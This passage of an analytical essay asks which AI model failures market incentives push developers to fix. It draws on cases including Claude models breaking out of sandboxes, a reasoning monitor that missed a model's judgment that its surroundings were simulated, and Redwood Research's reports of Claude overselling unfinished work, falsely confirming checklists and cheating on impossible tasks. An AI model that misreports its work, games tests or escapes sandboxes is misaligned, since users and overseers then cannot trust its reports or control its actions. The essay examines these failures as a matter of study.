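Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check either the original start date or the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in an October filing that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, and it released new products before and after that filing. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise suggests little about how investors saw the delay.

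Forecasters expect the six-week delay to have little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it will push back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

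A second measure may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that continuing these waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

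These results come from one forecasting model, whose assumptions could be badly wrong. Still, the delay is small next to the recent acceleration. The nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the company could stop all research for six weeks and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

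The delay could have a larger effect if rivals copied it. Amodei says safety practices spread partly through recruiting. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising outside evaluators deep access, though thezvi thinks neither company has fully delivered. A developer gives up much less by inviting evaluators than by falling behind, so whether rivals also slow down will be a harder test of the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues.

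### Which failures get corrected

These cases suggest the hypothesis that market incentives lead developers to correct a failure when outsiders can see it, know whose model caused it, and can penalise the developer for it. Incentives would do less to correct failures that stay hidden or to reduce risks that every developer shares.

| Problem | Visible to outsiders | Clear who caused it | Costly to the developer | What happened |
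|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Within days | Yes | Ridicule, though some users liked it | Withdrawal in three days, better scores later |
| Grok's images | Yes | Yes | Little until governments acted | Limits after months, with large gaps |
| Claude's break-ins | Only after Anthropic disclosed them | Yes | Reputation and scrutiny | From 39% to 3.1% on a related test |
| Danger from racing | Partly | No | Mostly falls on others | Weaker pledges, one short delay |

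Grok's images show that publicity isn't enough when the cost falls mainly on other people.

The break-ins fit this pattern less well, because they were hidden until Anthropic searched its own records. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted that search, so a visible failure at one developer may push others to look for hidden failures of their own. The April freeze is a clearer exception, since Anthropic was fixing problems that outsiders didn't know about.

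Some failures may be hidden from the developer as well, and commercial penalties can't make a company fix a failure that nobody has noticed. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents, and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

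A list of scandals is also a biased sample, because it includes only failures that became visible. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers would choose a range of faults in advance, have independent raters judge how visible and costly each one is, and track all of them through several generations of models. The system card for Mythos 5.2 hints at what they might find. The sandbox figures improved, but thezvi noticed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that some measures of harmlessness had slipped, although most scores remained very high and the scoring itself may often be at fault.

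### Why models still oversell their work

In April 2026, an author at Redwood Research described Claude models overselling unfinished work. Customers dislike this behaviour, yet it persisted from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new way of running its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, the model described leaving the old functions in use as a deliberate choice to keep them working. When the author asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said no. In other work, the author required the model to confirm that it had completed a checklist before stopping, and it sometimes confirmed this when it had not. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

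A customer who discovers this will trust the product less, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to fix it. Redwood's author mainly blames technical difficulty. If whatever grades the model's work during training can't easily tell whether a task is complete, it will reward work that only looks complete. Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview support this explanation. The model cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, roughly as often as earlier models, even though Anthropic, the author guesses, was trying to bring the rate down.

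Weak incentives could have the same result, because a task that is hard for a grader to check is usually hard for a customer to check too. In the earlier one-developer case with β at 0.5, if customers notice only one failure in eight, the developer loses an eighth as much from each failure on average and allows twice as many. A task that is about 2.8 times as error-prone also doubles the number of failures, even if customers notice every one. An observer who sees only the failure rate can't tell which of these has happened.

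Comparing faults within one model helps more. Stopping early for no good reason is easier to notice than a subtly misleading summary, and the author is more confident that companies will greatly reduce it. If they do, visibility probably matters. But a fault that is easy to notice is also easier to train against, so even this comparison wouldn't fully separate the two explanations.

The author's attempts to work around the problem suggest that money matters as well as technical difficulty. The author used special instructions and a second AI to review the work, which solved roughly 80% of one aspect of the problem and half of another but made the work slower and sometimes worse. A developer could probably do better by paying experts to grade more of the training, if it expected customers to reward the result. Technical difficulty seems to better explain why the fault exists, while incentives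 affect how much a company will spend to reduce it.

Any fix may also be narrow. A developer could collect good training data for the tasks that matter most to its own AI research, where results are fairly easy to verify, and leave the model just as unreliable on safety research that even experts find hard to judge. Redwood's author gave a 70% chance that the overselling and related faults would be much rarer within a year on work like the author's own, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. The author thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about the answer.
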